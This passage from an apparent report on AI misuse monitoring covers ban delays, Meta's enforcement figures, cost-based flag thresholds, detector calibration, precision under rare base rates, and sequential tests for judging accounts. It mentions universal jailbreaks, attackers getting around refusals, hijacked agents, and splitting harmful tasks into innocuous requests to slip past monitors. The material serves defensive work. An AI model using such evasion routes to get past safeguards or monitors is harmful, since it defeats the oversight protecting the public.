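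Suppose an attack becomes feasible only after 60 answered requests, at two a day. Without safeguards, this takes 30 days. Getting around the model's refusals adds 20 days, and three bans add five days each, for a total of 65. If 40% of attackers would persist for 30 days, 16% for 50 and 10% for 65, the safeguards together stop three-quarters of the attackers who would otherwise have reached 60 answered requests. The bans cause the drop from 16% to 10%, so they stop about 38% of the attackers whom the refusals did not stop. This 38% is an estimate of *e* for the three bans together.

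Clymer and colleagues also simulated what would happen if someone found a universal jailbreak, a technique that makes a model answer any question as if it had no safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to rise above the developer's limit, because attackers needed time to carry out their plans. A developer that always fixed such jailbreaks within one month would stay below the limit. But a month would be far too slow for an attack that needed only a few days of help, and Clymer and colleagues leave such threats to future work.

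Clymer and colleagues call this a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters. It treats a ban only as lost time and assumes a fixed number of attempts, so it leaves out deterrence. It also leaves out the harm to innocent users who lose their accounts. It is useful for ranking mainly because it replaces the vague question of whether bans work with two that a provider can investigate: how long a ban delays someone, and how many attackers would give up because of the delay.

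### Meta's change of priorities

In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began focusing its automated enforcement on illegal and high-severity violations and relying more on users' reports for less severe ones. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that the company had been removing millions of items a day, and that 10% to 20% of these removals may have been mistakes. Meta turned off automated systems that made too many errors, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal.

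Meta reported that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) said the reduction later exceeded 75%. The company then began publishing its precision, the share of its removals worldwide that were correct. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put it at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

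Some of the reduction in mistakes probably came from removing less content. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Facebook's spam removals fell from 730 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 366 million in the first quarter of 2025. The digital rights group SMEX argued that Meta had fewer false positives partly because it was looking for fewer violations. If the number of removals had stayed the same while the share that were wrong fell from between 10% and 20% to 8% or 9%, mistakes would have fallen by 10% to 60%. A reduction of more than 75% would also require fewer removals. The comparison is rough, though, because the 75% figure is for the United States, the later precision figures are worldwide, and the 10% to 20% estimate excludes action against large-scale spam attacks.

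Precision also doesn't count the harmful posts that Meta left up. For that, the company estimates prevalence, the share of content views that are of violating posts, by having reviewers label samples. It reported little change for most kinds of violation. The clearest exception was violent and graphic content on Facebook, for which Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and the other reports give these figures:

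| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's main explanation for the change |
|---|---:|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | (before the new policy) |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More violating posts; efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | New reviewer training and procedures |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The last figure is about three times the first, but the table doesn't show how much of the increase the new policy caused. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Fourth Quarter 2024* (2025) shows that violent content was already increasing on Instagram before the change, because of adjustments to detection. But Meta attributed a further rise in the second quarter of 2025 to its efforts to reduce mistakes, which is good evidence that the policy did some harm. Later figures are hard to compare because reviewers changed how they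 labeled the samples, and Meta has since said it would also use AI tools in the measurement.

The stable figures for other violations need similar caution. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, in *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025), warned that Meta could stop enforcement in 97% of key policy areas. The published prevalence figures do not suggest a collapse on that scale. But the campaign group also pointed out that Meta had changed its hate speech rules, and posts the new rules allow no longer count as violations, however many people see them.

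Without a comparison group that kept the old policy, the before-and-after figures can't separate the effects of the policy change from those of news events, new rules and new ways of measuring. They are even less informative about whether Meta caught more cases of grave harm, which was the purpose of focusing on them. The company's reports of child sexual exploitation rose from over 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2025 to over 2.6 million in the fourth. As with Anthropic's child-safety figures, the increase could reflect better detection, more offending or both.

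An AI provider would also find the policy harder to copy. When Meta stops searching for a minor violation, other users can still see the post and report it. Nobody else sees most conversations with a chatbot, so a provider that stopped looking for a kind of misuse might never hear about it.

### Objections to concentrating on grave harms

Many small harms can together exceed the harm of a single disaster. In the invented example, the low-harm violations cause only $1 million of preventable harm, compared with $50 million from the dangerous accounts. But if the average minor violation did $1,000 of harm instead of $20, the totals would be equal. Fraud could plausibly reach that level, and its total harm is easy to overlook when reviewers consider one case at a time. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates incidents on five levels from negligible to catastrophic, but by its own description it doesn't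 capture diffuse harms that build up across many events.

A provider can add up the total harm from each kind of violation before deciding that it is minor. It can also handle most small violations automatically, with warnings or blocked replies, and keep its reviewers for cases that need judgment. The argument for concentrating on grave harms applies most strongly to reviewers' time, which is scarce, and much less to automated checks that cost almost nothing to run.

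Another objection is that minor violations can precede serious ones, so ignoring them would mean missing early warnings. Suppose that half of the 100 dangerous accounts had earlier committed a minor violation, compared with 2% of all other accounts. An account with a minor violation would then be about 25 times as likely to be dangerous as the average account, but only 50 of the roughly 200,000 such accounts would be dangerous, or one in 4,000. Recording minor violations and considering them if something more serious appears would preserve the warning without requiring anyone to review them all.

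Many minor violators also mean no harm. In 2025 Meta let some users erase a first, non-severe violation by completing a short course on its rules. Nearly half of those who answered a question about their violation said they hadn't known the rule. People willing to take the course may be unusually cooperative, and some may have been making excuses, but the result gives little support to the idea that a typical first offense leads to worse ones.

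Critics can also object that the severity estimates are speculative. Nobody has good data on attacks that have never happened, and a team could justify almost any priority by imagining a large enough catastrophe. OpenAI's criteria limit this somewhat by requiring a plausible causal path to the harm and a way to measure the relevant capability. A provider can also test its ranking against a range of severities, as in the table of break-even values, and treat two kinds of violation as equal if their order depends on a guess.

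A team that declines to estimate severity and takes cases in order of arrival is in effect treating them all as equally severe. Scheuerman and colleagues compare moderation with emergency calls, which dispatchers sort by danger to people. They conclude that ranking harms may be uncomfortable but is unavoidable when resources are limited.

Some legal duties, however, apply regardless of how a case ranks. US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it, even if a reviewer could prevent more harm by working on another case. Sanctions laws can forbid a company to serve certain people or places, even if a particular customer would do no harm. A provider has to meet these duties first and rank only the remaining cases. If these duties took up 200 of the invented service's 1,000 monthly reviews, the expected-harm formula would apply to the other 800.

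## Setting the threshold for a flag

A detector usually gives each account a score, and the provider flags accounts that score above a threshold it chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous accounts but also flags more harmless ones. The best threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is and how many flags the staff can review.

### The cost-based rule

Let *p* be the probability that an account is dangerous, *c* the cost of acting on a harmless account, and *h* the harm averted by acting on a dangerous one. On average, acting averts *ph* of harm and costs (1 − *p*)*c*, so it is worthwhile when:

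$$ph > (1-p)c \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{c}{c+h}$$

If *c* and *h* are equal, the provider should act when danger is more likely than not. If *h* is 99 times *c*, it should act when the probability of danger is above 1%.

Doctors use the same rule to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) credit the rule to the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer and write the threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing *B* with *h* and *H* with *c* gives the formula above.

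On the invented service, a flag sends an account to a reviewer. Suppose a review costs $50. In the earlier example, closing an account that was certainly dangerous averted $500,000 of expected harm, so the threshold for a review is a $50 / $500,000, or 0.01%, chance that the account is dangerous. The average account has a 0.001% chance, so an account is worth reviewing once the evidence makes it ten times as likely as average to be dangerous. The detector's 19,890 flags have a precision of 0.45%, which is well above the threshold.

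The rule can go badly wrong if it leaves out an option. Suppose that closing a harmless account does $1,000 of damage. The threshold for closing accounts would then be about 0.2%, which seems to justify closing all 19,890, including 220 harmless accounts for each dangerous one. But this threshold compares closing an account only with doing nothing, and the provider could also review it first. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) handles the same problem in medicine with two thresholds for the probability of disease. Doctors withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat above the upper one and order a test in between. If reviews were always right and caused no delay, closing an account without one would save the $50 cost of the review but risk $1,000 of damage, so the account would have to be at least 95% likely to be dangerous to justify skipping the review. Harsher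 sanctions also need higher thresholds than mild ones.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting an outcome twice, which happens when doctors define a disease by the event that treatment should prevent. A provider would make the same mistake if it defined *p* as the probability of a successful attack. The $500,000 already reflects that AI raises an attack's chance of success by only two percentage points, so the provider would discount for failure twice and flag too few accounts.

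Anyone who judges a detector by its accuracy is also choosing how to weigh missed dangers against false alarms, probably without meaning to. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that accuracy treats the two errors as equally bad. They used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024, and accuracy was the most common measure at two of them.

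### Calibration

The cost-based rule requires a probability, but a detector's score may not be one. A detector is calibrated if about 1% of the accounts it scores at 1% are dangerous, about 2% of those it scores at 2%, and so on. If the detector is calibrated, the provider can use *c*/(*c* + *h*) directly as the score threshold. Otherwise, that threshold can flag far too many accounts or far too few.

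Training data is a common source of the problem, because developers often include a much larger share of dangerous examples than a real service would have. Suppose half the examples in a training set were dangerous, and the detector gives an account a score of 99.9%, which is odds of 999 to 1. That score assumes that half of all accounts are dangerous. On the invented service the starting odds are 1 to 99,999, so the corrected odds are 999 to 99,999, or a probability of about 1%. That is high enough to justify a review but far too low to justify a ban.

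A team can often correct scores by comparing them with the true labels on a sample. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tests models that screen conversations for harmful content, and measures the average gap between their confidence and their accuracy. For one model, adjusting all the scores with a single number reduced the gap from 4.3% to 1.5%.

A small average calibration gap does not make a detector useful when danger is rare. A detector that gave every account on the invented service a probability of 0.001% would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because it could not tell dangerous accounts from the rest. The average can also hide the most damaging mistakes, so *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) separately counts wrong answers given with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard was one of the best models in that comparison at telling harmful text from harmless, but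 it did poorly on this count and on calibration.

Rescaling scores cannot separate accounts that have the same score. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* describes a model that reasons before giving its verdict and puts 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. When it could flag only 1% of harmless content, its recall fell to about a tenth of its previous level. Asking a general-purpose model for a score has a similar drawback. In *ConformalGuard* (2026), a study of language models as classifiers, Claude gave only 11 distinct scores and GPT-4o gave 10.

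*ConformalGuard* also notes that standard ways of calibrating a model don't guarantee any particular false-positive rate. It tests conformal calibration, which uses labeled cases to set the threshold before deployment. In a simple version, the team scores a sample of accounts known to be harmless and picks a threshold that only a chosen share of them exceed. Averaged over possible samples, the chance that a new harmless account is flagged is then no higher than that share. Guaranteeing a rate of 5% requires at least 19 harmless accounts, and guaranteeing 0.005% requires at least 19,999.

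The guarantee holds only if new accounts resemble those in the sample, and thresholds often work less well on new data. *UniGuard* (2026) reports on a screening model whose threshold let it decide at least 80% of development cases itself and pass on the rest. On three unfamiliar benchmarks, a version without the study's calibration training decided only 34% to 42% of cases. In the tests of detectors for hijacked AI agents described earlier, Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of the agents' tools to imitate a service where every tool is new. One detector's false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66% at the same threshold.

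Even within one service, a single threshold can affect users differently. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) found that a detector's scores shifted between groups of similar inputs. If biology questions tend to score higher than cooking questions, for instance, a threshold that is right on average will flag too many harmless biology questions. The paper used a small labeled sample to rescale each group's scores separately.

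### ROC and precision-recall curves

Every threshold gives a different combination of recall and false-positive rate. Plotting recall against the false-positive rate for all thresholds produces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, called AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous account scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUROC is 0.5 for a detector that guesses and 1 for a perfect detector.

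Neither axis of the ROC curve depends on the base rate, so the curve looks the same whether one account in two is dangerous or one in 100,000. The invented detector catches 90% of dangerous accounts and flags 0.2% of others, which puts it near the top left corner of the plot, where a perfect detector would be. The area under straight lines from that point to the two ends of the curve would be 0.95, even though only one flag in 221 is correct.

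A precision-recall curve shows this weakness because it plots precision against recall. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) illustrates the difference with 20 cases. A classifier with 60% recall and a 40% false-positive rate has a precision of 60% if ten of the cases are positive and 33% if five are, but its point on the ROC plot is the same either way. On a precision-recall plot, random guessing has a precision equal to the base rate, which is 0.001% for the invented service.

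Abbasi and colleagues measured how much this matters for detectors of hijacked agents. In the 11 earlier evaluations they examined, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. They calculated what would happen if attacks made up 2% of sessions:

| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Alerts per 1,000 sessions | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Logistic regression | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 203 | 7.6% |
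| Recurrent neural network | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 58 | 23.8% |
| AlignmentCheck, run on Llama 3.3 | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 233 | 7.3% |

The logistic regression, a simple statistical model, raised about 12 false alerts for every true one despite an AUROC of 0.879. Its precision fell to 3.9% when all the harmless sessions were hard negatives, because it flagged 39% of those but only 12% of ordinary harmless sessions. Its precision would have been 0.4% with the original mix of harmless sessions and an attack rate of 0.1%. The neural network's AUROC was only 0.057 higher, but its precision was three times as high.

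A balanced test set can make precision, the share of flagged messages that are actually harmful, look much better than it will be in use. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and abuse. On English messages about social engineering (manipulating people into giving up money or information), the service caught 92.5% of harmful messages and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. All of the false flags fell on hard negatives, which are harmless messages that resemble harmful ones. About half the test messages were harmful, so precision was 95.7%. If only 1% had been harmful, precision would have been about 18% by Bayes' rule, and Tuzhykov's cautious lower estimate, which allows for the small sample, was 8.3%. Another company commissioned the study and all the messages were synthetic, so these rates may not hold for real users.

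*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the area under the precision-recall curve is not always the better measure for rare events, although some researchers conclude from results like these that it is. Suppose a detector ranks a harmless account just above a dangerous one. Correcting that mistake improves AUROC by the same amount wherever it occurs in the ranking, but it improves the precision-recall area more if it occurs near the top. The precision-recall area is therefore a better fit for a provider that reviews only its highest-scoring accounts, whether dangerous accounts are rare or common.

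Choosing detectors this way could also favor common kinds of misuse over rare ones. In simulations with two groups, one with five times as many positive cases as the other, McDermott and colleagues found that selecting for a larger area under the precision-recall curve favored the group with more positive cases. A provider could similarly choose a detector that is better at finding hackers but no better, or even worse, at finding the much rarer people developing weapons. Reporting recall separately for each kind of misuse would reveal the problem.

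### What a 5% false-positive rate means at scale

Developers can also compare detectors by fixing the false-positive rate and measuring recall. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to evaluate Iris, a classifier that scores users' requests and AI models' responses in 14 categories of harm. When each model could flag at most 5% of safe items, Iris caught 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful responses.

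Iris and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had nearly equal F1 scores on requests, at 88.8% and 88.5%. F1 combines precision and recall. But at the 5% limit, DeepSeek caught only 46.6% of harmful requests. Its scores clustered near zero and one, so a threshold strict enough to meet the limit also missed many real violations. Iris's developers built the benchmark, which may favor their model, though the problem with clustered scores also appears in the other studies.

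A 5% limit on false positives is useful for comparing models but would overwhelm the invented service. Flagging 5% of the 9,999,900 accounts that are not dangerous would produce about 500,000 false flags a month. Even if the detector caught 78.6% of the dangerous accounts, only about one flag in 6,400 would be correct, and the staff would need nearly 42 years to review one month's flags. The problem is worse with Iris because it judges individual requests and responses. At 50 messages per account, the service would receive 500 million messages a month, and a 5% false positive rate would flag about 25 million harmless ones.

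The benchmark is also too small to show how Iris would perform at a threshold the service could use. It contains 1,716 safe requests. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.005% would flag fewer than one of them on average, so the test couldn't distinguish that rate from one ten times higher. Ovalle and colleagues advise teams to set thresholds using a labeled sample of their own conversations. Teams also need to check the categories they care about most, because at the 5% limit, Iris caught 82% of harmful requests about biological weapons but only 61% of those about chemical weapons.

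### Matching flags to reviewers' capacity

Suppose the invented service keeps the same detector but raises the threshold, so that it flags 60% of dangerous accounts, 0.5% of low-harm violators and 0.005% of compliant users. If the staff spend their 1,000 monthly reviews on flagged accounts picked at random, the two thresholds compare as follows:

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
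| Dangerous accounts flagged | 90 | 60 |
| Low-harm violators flagged | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Compliant accounts flagged | 9,800 | 490 |
| Total flags | 19,890 | 1,550 |
| Precision | 0.45% | 3.9% |
| Dangerous accounts found in 1,000 reviews | 4.5 | 39 |

The stricter threshold has lower recall, yet it leads the staff to more than eight times as many dangerous accounts. At the looser threshold, the detector catches 30 more dangerous accounts, but it also adds 18,310 harmless ones to the queue, and most of the dangerous ones go unread. If the staff review a random selection of *K* accounts from a queue of *N* flags, *T* of which are correct, the number they expect to find is:

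$$\text{dangerous accounts found} = T \times \min\left(1, \frac{K}{N}\right)$$

Raising the threshold helps as long as *N* is larger than *K* and each increase removes a larger share of the false flags than of the correct ones. Once *N* falls below *K*, raising the threshold further only leaves reviewers idle. The best fixed threshold for this staff would therefore produce about 1,000 flags.

The provider can get the same benefit without a fixed threshold by sorting accounts by score and having staff start at the top. The 1,550 accounts above the stricter threshold are the first 1,550 in the looser queue. The top 1,000 would contain about 39 dangerous accounts, as before, if scores within that group carried no information, and more, up to all 60, if higher scores still meant greater danger. Sorting also spares the provider from resetting a threshold when the number of flags changes from month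 to month.

This works only if the scores distinguish between accounts near the top. If 5,000 accounts tied for the highest score, as could happen with a model that gives only ten distinct scores, the staff would be choosing among them at random. The staff also can't wait until the end of the month to sort the list, because someone may be planning an attack for next week. A provider would instead sort the queue continuously, so that new high-scoring cases move ahead of older, lower-scoring ones.

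The cost-based rule remains useful for deciding how many reviewers to employ. The looser threshold flags 18,340 additional accounts, of which 30, or one in 611, are dangerous. Reviewing one of these additional accounts would avert about $800 of expected harm and cost $50 in staff time. Hiring more reviewers would pay off even if the estimate of harm were ten times too high. A cheaper second check on the flags might achieve the same result.

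### Intrusion alarms and polygraphs

Computer security specialists have faced the same problem. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson imagined a small computer network that produced 1,000,000 log records and suffered two intrusions a day. Each intrusion affected about ten records, so Axelsson treated every ten records as one event. The base rate was therefore two intrusions per 100,000 events, twice the base rate of danger on the invented service.

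With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the network would have about one false alarm a day. In that case, 66% of alarms would be real if the detector caught every intrusion, and 58% if it caught 70% of them. With a rate of 1 in 1,000, the network would have 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of alarms would be real even if the detector caught every intrusion. When Axelsson compared these requirements with published tests, several detectors had false-alarm rates between ten and 1,000 times too high, although a few came close to the target.

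Drawing on studies of power stations, factories and ships, Axelsson also argued that most operators would lose faith in a system if half its alarms were false. By that standard, most reviewers would lose faith in even the stricter queue on the invented service, where 96% of flags are false alarms about danger. The comparison is imperfect because reading doubtful cases is a reviewer's main job, not an interruption to other work, and because many of the flagged accounts have broken some rule. But Axelsson's concern is still a reason to measure whether reviewers become less careful as the share of real cases falls.

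The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) uses a hypothetical example to show what changing the threshold can and cannot achieve. In the example, a US government agency gives lie-detector tests to 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. The test is assumed to have an accuracy index (the area under the ROC curve) of 0.90, which is better than the evidence on real polygraphs supports.

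| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---:|---:|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Share of failures who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The strict setting classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but it misses eight of the ten spies. The sensitive setting puts 1,598 loyal employees under suspicion. Other thresholds would give results in between, but finding most of the spies without implicating hundreds of innocent people would require a better test.

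The National Research Council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for agencies to rely on in screening employees. It said that if agencies used the test anyway, a failed result should lead only to further investigation and never directly to action against the employee. It also warned that overconfidence in the test could lead agencies to relax their other precautions. An AI provider that closely reviewed a small number of flags could become overconfident in the same way if it took the quality of those cases as evidence that it was missing few others.

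### Fixing an error rate, a workload or a cost

A provider can set its threshold by fixing the false-positive rate, recall, the number of reviews or the relative cost of mistakes.

Setting a fixed false-positive rate caps each harmless user's chance of being flagged by mistake. This is a good rule when a flag has immediate consequences, such as blocking a reply, and when fairness requires the same limit for everyone. But it doesn't limit the total number of flags. If the service doubled in size, the number of false flags would double too, and the rule would allow this no matter how little danger the flags revealed.

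Setting the threshold to reach a target recall makes sense when a miss is nearly intolerable and checking a flag takes very little work. Otherwise, it is hard to defend for rare dangers, because the provider can't know whether it has reached the target. Measuring recall to within a few percentage points takes hundreds of confirmed dangerous accounts, more than the invented service has. Recall may also fall below the target in use. Abbasi and colleagues set each detector's threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in its training data, but the neural network in the table caught 68% of those in new data.

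If reviewers' time is the main constraint and a flag leads only to a review, the provider can flag a fixed number of cases. Flores and colleagues recommend judging detectors in this situation by precision or recall among the top *K* cases, where *K* is the number that staff can handle. However, the workload then stays the same whatever happens on the service. In a quiet month, staff will read accounts that are barely suspicious, and during a wave of attacks they will run out of time before reaching serious cases.

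The rule with the best justification is to minimize expected cost, since it takes account of both kinds of mistake and can also show whether the workload is too small. Flores and colleagues describe a measure called net benefit that makes the comparison easy. For a cost-based threshold *t*, it is:

$$\text{net benefit} = \text{correct flags} - \text{false flags} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

The fraction converts false flags into an equivalent number of missed dangers. If staff could review every flag, and *t* were 0.01% as in the earlier calculation, the looser threshold would have a net benefit of 88 and the stricter one 60. If reviews were so burdensome that *t* was 1%, the looser threshold would score −110 and the stricter one 45. The two are equal when *t* is about 0.16%, so the team can choose between them without knowing *t* exactly, as long as it is confident enough that *t* is above or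 below that value. If its estimates of *t* range widely on both sides, expected cost can't show which threshold is better, and basing the threshold on a fixed workload is easier to defend.

For the invented service, the most sensible arrangement is to fix the monthly review workload, use expected cost to set its size, and strictly limit the false-positive rate of any automatic action that affects users. The staff should also record the score of the last account they review each month. If that score rises while the detector stays the same, they are leaving increasingly suspicious accounts unread, and the provider needs more reviewers or a better detector.

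## From flagged messages to a judgment on an account

Most detectors score messages or conversations, but a provider warns or bans accounts. It therefore has to combine many small pieces of evidence into one judgment. The simplest way is to count an account's flags and act when there are enough of them, but this treats heavy users unfairly.

### Why heavy users collect false flags

Suppose a detector wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000, and its mistakes are independent of one another. If *f* is this error rate, the chance that a harmless user gets at least one false flag in *n* messages is:

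$$1-(1-f)^n$$

Someone who sends 20 messages a month has a 0.2% chance of being falsely flagged that month. For someone who sends 1,000, the chance is 9.5% in a month and 91% over two years.

Waiting for several flags reduces the number of mistakes but concentrates them on heavy users. Accounts on the invented service send an average of 50 messages a month. Suppose that 1% of them send 1,000 each and the rest send about 40. Harmless accounts would then collect false flags as follows:

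| False flags in a month | Heavy users | Everyone else | Heavy users' share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At least 1 | 9,500 | 39,900 | 19% |
| At least 2 | 470 | 80 | 85% |
| At least 3 | 15 | 0.1 | 99% |

A "three strikes" rule would wrongly catch only about 15 people a month, but nearly all of them would be among the service's most active customers.

One safeguard is to limit false alarms per session instead of per check. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) did this in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* for a classifier that reads a model's internal activity while an AI agent works. They set its threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions. If a session contained 100 independent checks, each check could raise a false alarm only about once in 2,000 times. At that threshold, the classifier caught 93.1% of the harmful segments in a test, while a language model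 reading the text caught 72.7%.

### Rates, adjusted scores and time decay

An obvious way to avoid treating heavy users unfairly is to divide each user's flags by the number of messages they sent. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a monitoring method used at Anthropic and reports that providers commonly combine flags into measures such as a user's violation rate. But a rate is unreliable when a user has sent few messages, so using it is unfair to light users instead.

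A better score compares the number of flags with the number that a harmless person would get by chance after sending as many messages. The expected number of false flags is *λ* = *fn*, and the chance of getting *k* or more is approximately:

$$1-\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^j}{j!}$$

Here is how the three measures treat four accounts:

| Messages | Flags | Flags per 1,000 messages | Chance of this many false flags |
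|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 3 | 0.015% |
| 20 | 1 | 50 | 0.2% |
| 20 | 2 | 100 | 0.0002% |

A light user with one flag has a far higher flag rate than a heavy user with three. The adjusted score ranks the heavy user as more suspicious, because one false flag is much more likely to occur by chance than three. The score still depends on using the right *f* for each person. A security researcher's harmless messages get more false flags than a cook's, so the provider should estimate *f* from people who do similar work.

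Flags also pile up over the years, and time decay limits this. If each flag loses half its weight every 30 days, the average total for a harmless person who sends 1,000 messages a month levels off at about 0.14 flags. Without decay, it would rise to 2.4 after two years. But decay also gradually reduces the weight of early signs of a slow plan. A short half-life may suit spam, but it would suit weapons development poorly, because that can take many months.

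Real systems combine these ideas. Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models to businesses, scores its customers on how often their content is flagged, how severe that content is, whether the pattern is getting worse, and whether the behavior looks intentional. For example, repeated attempts to get around a model's safeguards raise the score.

### Combining flags with likelihood ratios

None of these remedies gives the probability that an account is dangerous. For that, the provider can apply Bayes' rule repeatedly, multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence:

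$$\text{final odds}=\text{starting odds}\times LR_1\times LR_2\times\cdots\times LR_k$$

Suppose the odds that an account is dangerous start at 1 to 100,000, and a dangerous account is 100 times as likely as any other to produce a given flag. One flag raises the odds to 1 to 1,000, two raise them to 1 to 10, and three raise them to 10 to 1, a probability of 91%.

That calculation is valid only if the flags are independent, meaning that a harmless account with one false flag is no more likely than other harmless accounts to get another. In practice, it is often more likely to. For example, if a novelist is flagged for a scene about a bomb, the next draft of the scene might have a 90% chance of triggering the detector again, compared with 95% for a real bomber's next request. The second and third flags then each have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.06, so the odds after three flags are still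 about 1 to 900, almost the same as after one.

Treating repeated mistakes as independent evidence would therefore make the provider 91% sure of something with a probability of about 0.1%. To avoid this, the provider can count flags on the same subject as one, or measure how often accounts that reviewers have cleared get flagged again. It can also look for other kinds of evidence, such as a suspicious payment record, which is stronger evidence than a fourth flag from the same classifier because it is less likely to share a cause with the first three.

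Messages that don't trigger a flag are evidence too. If the detector flags 1% of a dangerous account's messages and 0.01% of a harmless account's, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 100, while each unflagged message lowers the odds that the account is dangerous by about 1%. Three independent flags would leave the odds at roughly 8 to 1 if the account had sent 20 messages, but 1 to 2,000 if it had sent 1,000. Counting unflagged messages is another way to adjust for how much an account is used, but it assumes that dangerous people misuse the service at a steady rate. If someone does ordinary work for months before planning an attack, the unflagged messages from those months would lower the odds too much, because they are weak evidence about the plan.

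### When to decide and when to keep watching

The statistician Abraham Wald worked out a formal rule for when to stop collecting evidence during the Second World War, when he was helping the American military inspect equipment. His sequential probability ratio test updates the combined likelihood ratio after each observation. If the ratio reaches an upper boundary *A*, the tester decides that the account is dangerous. If it falls to a lower boundary *B*, the tester decides that the account is harmless, and anywhere in between the tester keeps watching. The boundaries are approximately:

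$$A=\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha},\qquad B=\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

Here *α* is the acceptable chance of judging a harmless account dangerous, and *β* the acceptable chance of judging a dangerous one harmless. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, if the observations are independent and their probabilities are known.

The base rate should determine *α*. With the common choice of 5%, and a *β* of 10%, *A* is 18, so the odds that an account reaching the boundary on the invented service is dangerous would be about 1 to 5,600. With an *α* of one in a million, *A* is 900,000, and the service would wrongly judge about ten harmless accounts to be dangerous while correctly identifying 90 dangerous ones.

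With the detector just described, the test would need roughly 330 messages on average to reach a decision about a dangerous account with that much certainty, or more than six months at 50 messages a month. A provider can shorten the wait by setting a much lower boundary for sending an account to a reviewer and keeping the high one for bans.

Wald's test also assumes that an account is either dangerous or harmless from the start. But a user's behavior can change, and accounts can change hands, so a provider can't clear an account once and stop looking. CUSUM, a variant that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, resets the evidence to its starting level whenever it falls below that level, so a long innocent history can't outweigh a sudden change. However, any harmless account will eventually raise an alarm if the provider keeps watching it.

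In practice, simpler rules can do about as well. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors based on sequential testing with a rule that raised an alarm as soon as one safety score crossed a fixed threshold. On recorded attempts to make a model misbehave, one of the sequential monitors caught the most unsafe conversations. The simple rule caught the most on another set of harmful exchanges, and it raised its alarms earlier on both sets. One likely reason is that each score already reflected all the text up to that point, so the latest score included much of the earlier evidence. The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of rule. With a scoring model trained for the task, the monitors caught nearly all the unsafe exchanges, but with a general-purpose one they caught less than 80%.

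### Misuse that no single message reveals

Adding up an account's flags doesn't help if no single message deserves one. Sumers and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user could be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, and only the pattern of requests distinguishes the two.

Monitors that read a whole conversation can recognize many such cases. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. When the user had divided a harmful task into innocuous requests, monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUROC of 0.95. But every monitor was poor at telling when the harm began. Pramod and colleagues counted a monitor as successful only if its first flag came between the agent's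 first harmful commitment and the completion of the task, typically a span of ten messages. Such a monitor may be good enough to support a later ban but not to stop the harm in time.

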